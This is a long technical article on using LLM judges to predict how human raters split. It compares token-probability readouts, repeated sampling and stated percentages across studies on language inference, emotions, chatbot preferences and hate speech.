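One verdict from this judge gives a better estimate of the human vote split than one person's vote, because the judge picks the majority answer 95% of the time and a random person picks it only 60% of the time. But two people's votes give a better estimate than any number of runs of the judge. Going from ten runs to a hundred reduces the judge's error by less than 4%.

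### Practical difficulties

The readout misses part of the judge's answer if the developer overlooks a way of writing a label. The label "contradiction" may be capitalized or split into several tokens, in which case the probability of the first token is not quite the probability of the label. Lee and colleagues avoided this by numbering the options and having the model answer with a digit. Wang and colleagues had their smaller models continue from a fixed phrase such as "Rating A:", so that the next token had to be the score.

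Interfaces also limit which token probabilities developers can see. In 2023, Lee and colleagues could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's models, and none from gpt-3.5-turbo. Wang and colleagues later got twenty from GPT-4o, which is enough for a choice between A and B. But when GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 99 without reasoning first, the scores among those twenty tokens accounted for only about 90% of the probability. Rescaling them to 100% makes the judge's spread look narrower than it is. Repeated sampling works with any interface because it needs only the text of the replies.

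High temperatures can make many of those replies invalid. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that raising the temperature in open-ended writing moved much of the probability to invalid continuations instead of rare valid ones. When the judge chooses from a short list of labels, invalid replies are easy to discard, but discarding them leaves fewer replies to count.

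The order of the answers is a more serious problem, since many judges favor an answer for being first or second. On pairs of chatbot answers, Wang and colleagues found that the verdicts of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, differed between the two orders about three to four times as much as GPT-4o's. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average, but this can make a judge that reacts only to order appear to predict an evenly divided public. If a judge always picks the first answer, it gives answer B 100% in one order and 0% in the other, which averages to 50%. Developers should compare the two results before averaging them, because 52% and 48% also average to 50% but show little effect of order.

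Repeated sampling also costs more, because ten runs need ten calls to the model, while a readout needs one, or two if both orders are used. For short labels the cost can be small. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* reports that its 640,000 responses cost about $400, which is 2.5 cents for forty responses to one text. Written reasoning costs far more because the judge has to write it again in every run.

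### An early test on language inference

Lee and colleagues tried both methods on ChaosNLI. Their models included GPT-3, several Flan-T5 models, which had been trained on similar tasks, and the chatbot Stable Vicuna. On a sample of 300 items, the choice of method made little difference for most models. With numbered options, text-davinci-003, the later of two GPT-3 versions they tried, had an average JS distance of 0.330 with a readout and 0.334 with repeated sampling. Stable Vicuna was the exception, at 0.328 with a readout and 0.504 with sampling. It may often have given responses with no valid answer, which the readout's formula ignores but their sampling formula does not.

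Larger models were not closer to the human votes. On the items taken from the MNLI dataset, text-davinci-003 had a JS distance of 0.373 from the human votes, while Flan-T5-XXL, with about a sixteenth as many parameters, had 0.271. Text-davinci-003 was far too confident. Its verdicts had an entropy below 0.1 on most items, while the human votes on the sentence pairs mostly had an entropy between 0.8 and 1.0. RoBERTa, a small classifier trained for this kind of task, was closer to the human votes than text-davinci-003 on every part of ChaosNLI.

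The researchers then selected the 100 items that divided people most. On these, the GPT-3 model's distance rose to 0.435. Stable Vicuna, the least accurate model on ChaosNLI as a whole, had the smallest distance, 0.189. It was unsure about nearly everything, so it matched people on the items where they were evenly divided, which Lee and colleagues call a coincidence.

They also compared the models' entropy with the human entropy on 318 items that other researchers had sorted by the cause of disagreement, and saw no link for any cause. All of these models are now several generations old, so the specific scores are out of date.

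### Four newer models on emotions

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) is a much larger test of repeated sampling. The researchers took 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, in which three to five people had labeled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". They asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B which emotions each comment expressed, ten times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Including 2,000 sentences from a second dataset, EmoBank, they collected 640,000 responses. For comparison, they read probabilities directly from a version of RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions.

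The table gives the average JS divergence from the human votes, in base 2, and the entropy correlation, which the researchers computed from ranks.

| Model | Divergence at temperature 0 | Divergence at temperature 1 | Divergence, all temperatures pooled | Entropy correlation, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.575 | 0.554 | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.576 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
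| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.636 | 0.568 | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.547 | 0.454 | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | – | – | 0.299 | 0.471 |

Some of this divergence is sampling noise. With three raters and a 60/40 split between two labels, even a perfect judge would have an average divergence of about 0.09, and with 28 labels the noise is probably greater. But RoBERTa's divergence was much lower, and it was subject to the same noise. Its lead may be somewhat inflated if the test included comments from RoBERTa's training data, and the researchers do not say whether they excluded them.

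Raising the temperature brought all four models closer to the human votes, though the change for GPT-5.4-mini was tiny. That model's entropy correlation did not improve either (0.216 at temperature 0 and 0.209 at temperature 1), while the other three models' correlations rose from between 0.11 and 0.16 to about 0.2. Even at temperature 0, where a judge should give the same answer every time, its verdict can be split because the prompt let the models list several emotions in one answer, such as "anger" and "annoyance". For GPT-5.4-mini, the number of emotions listed apparently carried all the information about human disagreement, and random sampling added none.

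On the 500 comments where all the annotators agreed, the four models' average divergence ranged from 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. A failure to anticipate disagreement cannot explain this gap, because there was no disagreement to anticipate. The models often chose different emotions from the annotators or added extra ones. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B all chose disapproval more often than people did, by 16 to 27 percentage points. On comments where no two annotators shared a label, the four models' divergence was higher still, between 0.57 and 0.65.

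Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the four models, but the researchers attribute this to its leaning toward "neutral", which led to fewer large errors. The pattern was the same on EmoBank, where raters score how pleasant, exciting and dominant a sentence feels, each from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error because its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, but its ratings of pleasantness and excitement followed people's ratings less closely than the other models' did. The EmoBank results compare average ratings, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can predict a split among raters.

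#### Emotions with and without telltale words

All four models matched the annotators much better on some emotions than on others. The researchers correlated the share of a model's answers that included an emotion with the share of annotators who chose it. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, which often comes with a "thank you", and 0.51 to 0.66 for love. It was only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization, both of which a reader usually has to infer from the situation.

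To test this explanation, the researchers scored each emotion for how openly its wording shows it. Half of the score measures how similar in meaning the emotion's name is to the comments people labeled with it. The other half is the share of those comments that contain a word listed for the emotion in a standard dictionary. Across the 28 labels, the score correlated at 0.51 with how well the models matched people. The dictionary half alone correlated at only 0.28, which could be chance, so the presence of particular words explains less than expected under this explanation.

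A model can achieve a high correlation for gratitude just by finding the comments that say thanks, since most annotators mark gratitude on those and almost none do elsewhere. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the model can predict when people will disagree about gratitude. The result is better evidence about which emotions a model recognizes than about whether its spread of answers matches the human spread.

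#### Simple corrections

The researchers also tried three corrections to bring the models' answers closer to the votes, fitting each on four-fifths of the comments and testing it on the rest. The first adjusts the temperature after the model has answered, making every distribution flatter or sharper. The second subtracts each model's average excess for each emotion, such as too large a share for disapproval. The third, isotonic regression, fits a separate non-decreasing curve for each emotion to convert the model's share into a human share.

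| Model | No correction | Temperature | Average excess | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but increased it for Qwen3-8B. Even for those three, it improved the predictions for only 62% to 64% of the comments. Adjusting the temperature had almost no effect, as one would expect if the main problem is that the models pick the wrong emotions. If they had picked the right ones with too much confidence, flatter distributions should have helped a lot.

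The researchers conclude that closing the gap takes training on labeled emotions, not a larger model. Their evidence about training is stronger than their evidence about size, because both open models had about 8 billion parameters and the other two were the small versions in their families. They also tested only one prompt, without examples or written reasoning. Methods that learn a correction from human ratings have since closed more of the gap, as a later section explains.

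### Better verdicts from the same distribution

A judge's distribution can be useful even if it does not match the human split. Wang and colleagues had four models rate chatbot answers from 1 to 9, and compared two ways of turning the score probabilities into a verdict. The usual way takes the mode, which is the most likely score. The alternative takes the mean, which is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives answer A an 8 with 60% probability and a 7 with 40%, and answer B an 8 with 70% and a 9 with 30%, the answers tie under the mode because both have a mode of 8. Their means are 7.6 and 8.3, so B wins under the mean.

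Across all the settings, including judges that see both answers at once, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges rated single answers without reasoning, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 88% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72% to 79% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is known to be better. Nearly all of the gain came from ties, where the mode gave both answers the same score. Ties made up 17% of the pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and the mean picked the right answer in about 70% of them. On the other pairs, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

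This does not show that the judge's spread matches the human spread. A verdict depends only on which answer comes out ahead, so forecasts of 51% and 99% for B count as equally right if B is the better answer. The test data also don't capture human disagreement. RewardBench has one correct answer per pair. MT-Bench has several human votes for many pairs, but Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons with a unanimous winner.

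They did use all 1,814 comparisons for a second measure, the squared difference between the judge's preference and the average human vote. For GPT-4o without reasoning, the mean reduced this error from 0.145 to 0.097. Always answering 50% would give an error of at least 0.156, so the judge's preferences carry information about the votes. But 62% of the comparisons were unanimous, and on those a judge lowers its error by being confident in the right winner. A judge could therefore do well on this measure without identifying which of the other comparisons were close.

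In an appendix, Wang and colleagues correlated the standard deviation of the human votes with that of the judge's distribution on the 961 MT-Bench comparisons with more than one vote. For GPT-4o the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27. For Llama-3.1-8B it was between 0.14 and 0.24 when the model gave scores, and about zero when it was asked only to choose the better answer. On 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.36 for ratings of correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness, but zero for complexity and verbosity.

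They also measured how far the votes would have to move along a scale from 0 to 1 to turn the judge's distribution into the human one. For helpfulness ratings, using GPT-4o's full distribution instead of its most likely score reduced this distance from 0.218 to 0.188. On MT-Bench the full distribution helped less. Under a version of the measure that penalizes large misses more heavily, putting all the probability at GPT-4o's mean, which predicts no disagreement, did better than using its full distribution.

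Wang and Li (2026) report a similar advantage over single labels in *Beyond Hard Labels*, where current models wrote out their probabilities. But a single label is easy to beat, because using one amounts to predicting that all the human voters will agree.

#### What the spread consists of

Written reasoning removes much of the spread. When GPT-4o chose between two MT-Bench answers, the average standard deviation of its verdict was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For single answers it fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Reasoning also reduced accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons where the judge gave scores and Wang and colleagues took the mean, though it usually helped when the judge only had to name the better answer. Wang and colleagues had each model write one piece of reasoning, using the most likely token at every step. Their figures therefore leave out how much a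 judge's verdict would vary from one piece of reasoning to another. Sampling new reasoning several times would recover some of that variation.

Some of the remaining spread has nothing to do with the answers. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's distributions had many separate peaks. Most of these fell on round numbers, though they could be mistaken for signs of rival groups of raters. After reasoning on MT-Bench, the model gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 3.6% each, compared with 0.2% for scores one point away. On a scale from 1 to 9, the separate peaks almost disappeared.

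### Can random sampling stand in for disagreement?

Lee and colleagues treat each run of a model as if it were a different annotator. But people disagree because they have different tastes, backgrounds and readings of a text, while a judge's runs differ because tokens are sampled at random. The emotion study calls the two phenomena "conceptually distinct" and uses sampling only to estimate the model's distribution, which it then compares with the human one.

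A judge's spread could still help predict human disagreement even if the two have different causes. An ambiguous comment, for example, could both divide readers and make the judge's verdict vary between runs. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) offers some support for this. In that study, 13 models and three human coders classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and the models disagreed with each other substantially more on the texts that divided the coders. This shows that some texts are hard for both people and models. It is weaker evidence that one judge's spread over repeated runs predicts human disagreement, because different models may disagree on a text even when each gives the same answer in every run.

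The reply also works better for some kinds of disagreement than for others. If people split on the carpet pair because it is unclear whether the stain is fresh, the same uncertainty may make a judge's verdicts vary. But if they split because some like short answers and others like long ones, the judge may have learned to strongly prefer long answers, and will then pick B every time, however many people prefer A. This could explain why GPT-4o's spread on HelpSteer2 followed human disagreement about correctness but not about verbosity. Wang and colleagues did not test the cause, though, and raters can disagree about how verbose an answer is without having different tastes.

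The link between model and human entropy is too weak to be of much use on its own. If both roughly follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.2, the tenth of items with the highest model entropy will average only about a third of a standard deviation above the mean in human entropy. With RoBERTa's correlation of 0.47, that figure would be about 0.8. A developer who already has a judge's token probabilities can use them as a hint about which items to check, but should not report them as the share of people who would choose each label.

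## Is it better to ask the judge for the percentages?

A judge's own verdicts are a poor guide to how people divide, but the judge may still give a good estimate when someone asks for one. The result is a verbalized distribution, meaning percentages that the judge writes out in its reply. For the carpet pair, a developer could use this prompt:

> Below are a question about removing red wine from a wool carpet and two answers, A and B. Imagine that 100 adults who use chatbots read both answers and each has to pick the more helpful one. Consider why they might disagree. How many of the 100 would pick B? Reply with one whole number from 0 to 100 in square brackets.

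The prompt names the rater population and requires each imagined rater to choose one answer, as the real raters had to. If the real raters received written guidelines, the prompt should include those too. Ni and colleagues included the original guidelines for each of their datasets.

If the judge replies "[60]", a program finds the number in brackets, divides it by 100 and assigns the remaining 40% to A. With more than two labels, the judge writes one number per label. These numbers do not always add up to 100, so the program divides each by their total, as it does with token probabilities. Replies of 55, 30 and 20 become 52%, 29% and 19%. If the total is far from 100, it is safer to ask again, because the judge may have misread the task. The program should also not divide by the total when raters could choose several labels.

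Asking the judge for a count out of 100 people avoids confusion between percentages and fractions. In their published hate-speech prompt, Ni and colleagues request a percentage but give "[0.3]" as the example, so a reply of "[1]" could mean either 1% or 100%.

### Four questions that sound alike

Asking for percentages changes the question as well as the form of the answer. Here is how a judge with an exact estimate of the 60/40 split should answer four questions about the carpet pair.

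| Question | Correct replies over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | The split does not settle this |
| Which answer would most raters prefer? | B every time |
| Draw one rater at random. Which answer does that rater pick? | B about 60 times |
| What share of raters would pick B? | 60% every time |

Counting verdicts gives the right split only if the judge is asked the third question and actually draws at random. A judge predicting the rater's choice should answer B every time, for the same reason that Wagner and Abend's gambler should always call heads on a coin that favors heads.

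The fourth question has a single best answer, "60", so the judge doesn't need to answer randomly. It can put nearly all its probability on that number and still predict a divided vote. Training that pushes a model toward its single best answer therefore does less harm here.

### What models can state and what they can sample

The comparison between asking a model to state a distribution and asking it to sample from one goes back to *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024). They first told a model a biased coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip, so any error had to come from how the model expressed the probability.

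They read the model's answer in three ways. They took its probabilities for "H" and "T" as the next token, counted the heads in a string of 30 flips it wrote, and had it state the distribution in words. The token probabilities were far from the coin's true odds, while the string and the stated distribution were much closer. Adjusting the temperature afterwards improved the token probabilities, but choosing the adjustment required knowing the right answers.

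Asking a model for 30 coin flips in one reply differs from asking for one flip 30 times. Within one reply, the model can take its earlier flips into account and correct for having written too many heads, which it can't do across separate runs. GPT-4's probability of writing "H" did change from one position in the string to the next.

Meister and colleagues then tested the models on real opinions. They took 100 questions from a set of American surveys and 100 from a set of international ones, and collected ratings of how likely people were to read each of 235 books. The models had to predict how a group, such as Democrats or women, had answered. The table gives the average total variation distance between the predictions and the real answers. Predicting an even split over the options scored 0.363.

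| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every model did best when it stated the percentages, and the token probabilities were worse than an even split. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They measure it as the percentage by which the error grows when the model writes a string instead of stating the percentages. The gap ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Opus.

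Some of this gap may be sampling noise. Thirty random draws from the true answers would be off by 0.115 on average. If the models' strings were equally random, and this noise were independent of the models' other errors, it would account for roughly half of GPT-4's gap and a quarter to a third of Opus's. But the strings may be less random, since a model can keep a tally as it writes.

A more important limit is that the prompts behind these averages named the group. Meister and colleagues also ran the American survey questions and the book ratings without naming a group. Stating the percentages then beat the written string in only 5 of 10 comparisons, compared with 19 of 20 when the prompt named a group. On the survey questions, nine of the ten results were no better than an even split. Stating the percentages still beat the token probabilities every time. Prompts for rating tasks often don't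 describe the raters, so the advantage over a written string may not apply to those tasks.

The models' stated percentages were also about as accurate as people's guesses. On the American surveys and the books, crowd workers' estimates of how a group had answered were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meister and colleagues do not find this very encouraging, because people are known to misjudge what their political opponents think.

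#### Newer models and random choice

These models are now old, but newer ones still struggle to choose at random. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. In 1,024 separate runs, it picked server C 70% of the time, B 30%, and the other two almost never. In their other tests, larger models and different temperatures did not solve the problem, although the models' written reasoning showed a good understanding of the distribution they had to follow.

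Two further results fit the coin-flip pattern. When the prompt listed all the earlier draws, Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its draws fairly evenly over the digits 0 to 9, much as GPT-4 could balance its string of flips. The later stages of training also seem to make the bias worse. With reasoning switched off, OLMo3-7B-Think gave one digit a probability of 69%, while the base model, before those stages, gave every digit between 5% and 14%.

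Gu and colleagues did not ask the models to state percentages or predict human votes, but their results make it unlikely that repeated sampling would recover a split, even from a model that could describe it correctly.

### 120 comparisons on rating tasks

Ni and colleagues compared the two methods on judging tasks. Their five datasets were chatbot preferences from HelpSteer2, the Gab Hate Corpus, and three yes-or-no questions from GoEmotions, on whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotions. For each dataset they tested 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, where the minority cast between a third and half of the votes.

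The models came in four sizes, from 8 to 70 billion parameters. At each size there was a conventional chatbot, tested with and without written reasoning, and a model trained for long reasoning. Each ran with and without examples in the prompt. Four sizes, three kinds of reasoning, five datasets and two kinds of prompt make 120 settings, and in each one Ni and colleagues compared a stated percentage with the share of ten sampled labels. (The next section covers what reasoning, size and examples do to the estimates.)

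| Measure | Settings in which stating won |
|---|---|
| Variance correlation, random items | 95.0% |
| Distributional error, random items | 92.5% |
| Distributional error, contested items | 98.3% |
| Majority label, random items | 28.3% |

A count of wins does not show how large they were, so the next table gives the distributional errors in percentage points, averaged over the twelve settings per dataset in which the prompt had no examples.

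| Dataset | Random items, stated | Random items, sampled | Contested items, stated | Contested items, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 26 | 35 | 22 | 38 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 20 | 20 | 24 | 41 |
| GoEmotions, positive | 23 | 26 | 27 | 39 |
| GoEmotions, negative | 24 | 31 | 25 | 43 |
| GoEmotions, ambiguous | 26 | 35 | 23 | 36 |

Sampling and stating percentages tied on random items from the Gab Hate Corpus, mainly because the 8B models did badly when they stated percentages. Seven of the nine settings in which sampling had the smaller error on random items involved an 8B model. Stating percentages was still much better at ranking the hate-speech posts by disagreement, with an average variance correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.20 for sampling.

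The judges' stated percentages were poor in absolute terms. On the contested items, they were off by 22 to 27 points on average. A constant answer of 50% would have been off by at most 17 points, because the minority share was never below a third.

Sampling usually did slightly better at finding the majority label. Over the same twelve settings, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.01 to 0.08 higher, depending on the dataset. Ni and colleagues conclude that predicting the majority and predicting how the votes split are different tasks and need separate tests.

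### What the comparison leaves open

These results don't establish that stated percentages are a better readout than counted verdicts, because the two halves of the experiment used different questions. The stated percentages came from asking what share of annotators would choose a label, while the sampled ones came from asking which label most annotators would choose, the second question in the earlier table.

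A judge that could predict every split exactly would therefore have failed the sampling test. If it were asked ten times which label most annotators would choose on a 60/40 item, it should give the majority label every time, and the count would then predict a unanimous vote. On the contested items, its error would be between 33 and 50 points. The sampled errors in the table are between 36 and 43 points, about what one would expect from judges that usually gave the right majority label. So the sampled errors on these items are large largely because the prompt asked for the majority label rather than the split.

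This also helps explain the reversal on majority labels, since one method asked the judge for the majority label directly and the other inferred it from whether the stated share was above 50%. A smaller complication is that the scoring dropped items whose predicted share was exactly 50%, so the two methods could drop different items.

The variance correlations have the same problem. When a judge predicts the majority's answer, its predictions vary only if it is uncertain which side will win. This may happen on a 52/48 item, but a well-informed judge should give the same prediction every time on a 70/30 item, even though 30% of the raters disagree with the majority.

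The two methods differed in more than the question. The conventional models stated their percentages at temperature 0 but produced their sampled labels at 0.7. Ten samples can only give multiples of 10%, and they add sampling noise. The published hate-speech prompt for sampling also asks for a 0 or a 1, then ends with a leftover instruction to "only give the percentage".

None of this weakens Ni and colleagues' practical advice to ask the judge for the split instead of counting its predictions of the majority label. But their experiment cannot separate the benefit of asking a better question from the benefit of having the judge write down a number.

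#### A cleaner test

A cleaner experiment would ask about the same quantity in both conditions. In one, the judge would repeatedly draw a rater at random from a described population and give that rater's choice. In the other, it would state the share of the same population that would choose each label. The items, guidelines, examples, temperature and amount of reasoning would stay the same. The number of runs should also match, so that the average of ten sets of stated percentages is compared with ten draws.

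A third condition could still have the judge write a number, but ask for the probability that most raters prefer B instead of the share who do. For a large group, the correct answer on the carpet pair is close to 100%. If judges gave about the same number to both questions, they would be confusing the two quantities, and changing the readout would not fix that.

The coin test nearly meets the first two conditions, but it involves no human ratings. The survey study offers a cleaner comparison than the rating study in that both the string and the stated percentages were meant to match the same group's answers. However, it did not test repeated separate draws, and it used opinions about politics or books rather than ratings of a text.

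#### Evidence from 2026 models

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared stated and simulated distributions on newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their data come from economic games and a personality survey. They produced each simulated distribution by prompting the model many times for one person's choice or trait and pooling the replies, and each stated distribution by asking a single question about the whole population.

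For four of the nine tasks, the table gives the Wasserstein distance from the human data, first for the simulated distribution and then for the stated one. The game results are on a scale from 0 to 100, the survey answers are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ages are in years.

| Task | Claude Opus 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move in a game | 26.7 / 8.9 | 24.9 / 6.5 | 21.3 / 5.4 |
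| Survey answer, given demographics | 0.73 / 0.36 | 0.88 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.41 |
| Survey answer, given the person's other answers | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.44 |
| Age, given personality scores | 3.7 / 5.9 | 7.2 / 5.3 | 1.7 / 1.9 |

Across all nine tasks, stating the percentages came closer to the human distribution than simulating did in 22 of 27 cases for these three models. The games show why simulation can fail badly. In one, a player decides how much of $100 to give to a stranger. When simulating, all nine commercial models had a distance of exactly 25.8 from the human choices, presumably because each model proposed the same amount every time, while people's choices varied a lot more.

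The two conditions again differ in more than the readout. In the games, the simulation prompt gives the model the role of a player and requests its move, without mentioning any population. This resembles asking a judge which answer is better and treating its verdicts as votes. In the survey tasks, the simulated replies use details about each person, which the single question about the population doesn't include. When those details included the person's other answers, simulation did better than stating the percentages for all three models, so more information about the individuals may outweigh the advantage of stating them.

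The advantage also depends on how a model was trained. Centaur-70B, which its developers fine-tuned on psychology experiments, had a distance of 16.9 when it simulated first moves and 32.3 when it stated their distribution. Training on individual human choices probably made it better at imitating people but worse at describing them as a group.

So general-purpose models from 2026 still seem to be better at stating a distribution than at giving individual answers that follow it. But no study in this section compared the two methods on a text-rating task with 2026 models, let alone with the question held fixed.

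### Problems with stated percentages

Stated percentages may well cluster on round numbers, as GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 99 did. This matters little for distributional error, because rounding to the nearest 10% moves a forecast by 2.5 points on average, which is small compared with errors of 20 points or more.

Rounding does more damage near 0% and 100%. If a judge rounds 3% down to 0%, the KL divergence can become infinite. Meister and colleagues chose total variation distance partly for this reason. Rounding also produces ties, so a developer who wants the hundred most divisive items may find several hundred with the same forecast.

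The order of the answers can affect a stated percentage as well as a verdict. The section on training covers the figures on order bias from *Judging with Confidence*. Gu and colleagues found that reordering a list of options changed which ones newer models tended to pick, though they measured sampled choices, not stated percentages. As with verdicts, developers should compare the estimates from both orders before averaging them.

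Wording may also matter. Meister and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rewording or negating a survey question changed a model's estimated opinions. Those studies concern survey answers, so they show a risk for stated splits but don't measure it. A simple check is to ask in separate runs how many of the 100 people would pick B and how many would pick A. If the replies are 65 and 50, which add up to more than 100, the judge is leaning toward whichever answer the question mentions.

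The number can also change from run to run, especially if the judge reasons first. Temperature 0 mostly hides this variation without making the estimate more accurate. Averaging four runs roughly halves the variation. As with repeated sampling, though, more runs do not remove an error they all share, such as overestimating how many people like long answers.

The forecast is the average of the judge's replies. Their spread measures how consistent the judge is, not how divided the human vote will be. Five replies between 58% and 63% are about as consistent as five replies of 95%, but the first set predicts a divided vote and the second a nearly unanimous one.

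## Do reasoning, examples or larger models improve the estimate?

A developer who asks a judge for percentages must also decide whether to have it reason first, whether to show it examples, and how large a model to use. Ni and colleagues varied all three. For this part of their study, they added DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which each have 671 billion parameters, to the models with 8 to 70 billion. Their results below are for stated percentages unless noted.

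### Why training on checkable answers might hurt

Conventional chatbots learn partly from human feedback, through training that rewards the answers people prefer. Developers train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

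This reward favors always giving the most likely answer, for the same reason that Wagner and Abend's gambler should always call heads on a coin biased toward heads. That is sensible in mathematics, but the habit might carry over to questions on which people legitimately differ. On the other hand, a judge that reasons at length could work out why different raters would choose different labels.

The table averages the published results over the five datasets and five model sizes. Errors are in percentage points.

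| Judge | Examples in prompt | Variance correlation, random items | Error, random items | Error, contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no reasoning | No | 0.22 | 25.4 | 26.0 |
| Conventional, chain of thought | No | 0.24 | 23.5 | 21.1 |
| Reasoning model | No | 0.24 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| Conventional, no reasoning | Yes | 0.19 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Conventional, chain of thought | Yes | 0.23 | 24.3 | 23.8 |
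| Reasoning model | Yes | 0.24 | 23.3 | 26.4 |

A chain of thought reduced the conventional models' error in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on contested ones. The reasoning models did well on random items but performed better in only 18% of the 50 comparisons on contested items. Ni and colleagues conclude that training models to reason significantly harms their prediction of disagreement when people are divided.

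I think that conclusion is too strong. The per-model results reproduce the 18% (9 wins out of 50) if each reasoning model has to beat the better of two results from its conventional counterpart, one with a chain of thought and one without. If all three were equally good, the reasoning model would win about a third of the time, so the fair benchmark is 33%, not 50%. The reasoning models won 11 of 50 comparisons against a chain of thought alone, and about half against no reasoning.

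The other reason is that only the largest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, learned through verifiable rewards. DeepSeek made the four smaller ones by distillation, training existing models to imitate text that R1 wrote. On contested items, these four beat their conventional counterparts that used a chain of thought in 5 of 40 comparisons, while R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 in 6 of 10. Without examples, R1 and V3 had almost the same average error, 21.7 and 21.4 points. Ten comparisons can't show that R1 is better, but they don't suggest that the reward itself made the estimates worse.

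Forcing the reasoning models to think longer rarely helped. When a model produced its end-of-thinking marker, Ni and colleagues replaced it with "Wait", up to twice. One extension reduced the error on random items in 65% of 40 comparisons. On contested items it did so in 60%, which was not statistically significant. However, the reasoning models outperformed the others in 62.5% of comparisons when the prompt asked for the majority label and the researchers counted ten sampled answers. One might expect this from training on single answers.

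#### Assuming that everyone reads the guideline alike

To see what the reasoning models did differently, Ni and colleagues read the reasoning for 40 items on which R1 and V3 gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that all raters would apply it the same way. V3's reasoning focused more on how people from different backgrounds might react, although both models had the same prompt, which told them to consider context and possible disagreement.

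One post mocked "the left" for panicking over a Supreme Court retirement. It contained no slurs or profanity, and R1 tends to predict that raters will agree on such posts. V3's answer cited the possibility that people who identify with the left would find references like this offensive.

V3 sometimes predicts disagreement where raters agree. Conventional models gave higher hate-speech scores to posts with capital letters or exclamation marks. None of the actual raters saw hate speech in a post reading "DEFEND EUROPA", but one conventional model predicted that 60% would, and a reasoning model predicted 30%.

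The difference in reasoning is a plausible partial explanation, but it was found on items where R1 and V3 diverged, so the 85% doesn't describe their reasoning in general. R1 and V3 were also the only pair in which the reasoning model was not clearly worse on contested items.

### Could a constant answer of 50% do better?

On contested items, where the minority share is at least a third, always answering 50% is off by at most 16.7 points. Without examples, the models did worse on average, with errors of 19.3 to 29.4 points across the datasets and kinds of reasoning. Only five of the 150 results for individual models had errors below 16.7 points. Ni and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their selection rule and results.

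The comparison is biased against the models, though, because the researchers chose the items based on their votes. Suppose 20% of the rater population would call a post hateful. Exactly two of five raters will do so about 20% of the time, which puts the post in the contested set with an observed share of 40%. A judge that correctly predicted 20% is then off by 20 points, while a constant answer of 50% is off by 10. Any forecaster that predicts the true population shares will look too confident on items chosen this way.

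The same selection favors whichever judge predicts more disagreement, whether or not that prediction is well founded. When R1 and V3 differed on the posts that Ni and colleagues examined, V3's prediction was more divided 87.5% of the time. Predicting more disagreement helps on items chosen for being divided and hurts on ordinary ones. This is consistent with the table, where the reasoning models had the smallest average error on random items. A fairer test would choose contested items using half of the votes and score the forecasts on the other half, but that requires more raters than most of these items have.

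### What later tests found about reasoning

The models in this comparison date from early 2025 or before. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including ChaosNLI, opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. They had chatbots state percentages and scored them by

S = 100 × (1 − model's error / even split's error),

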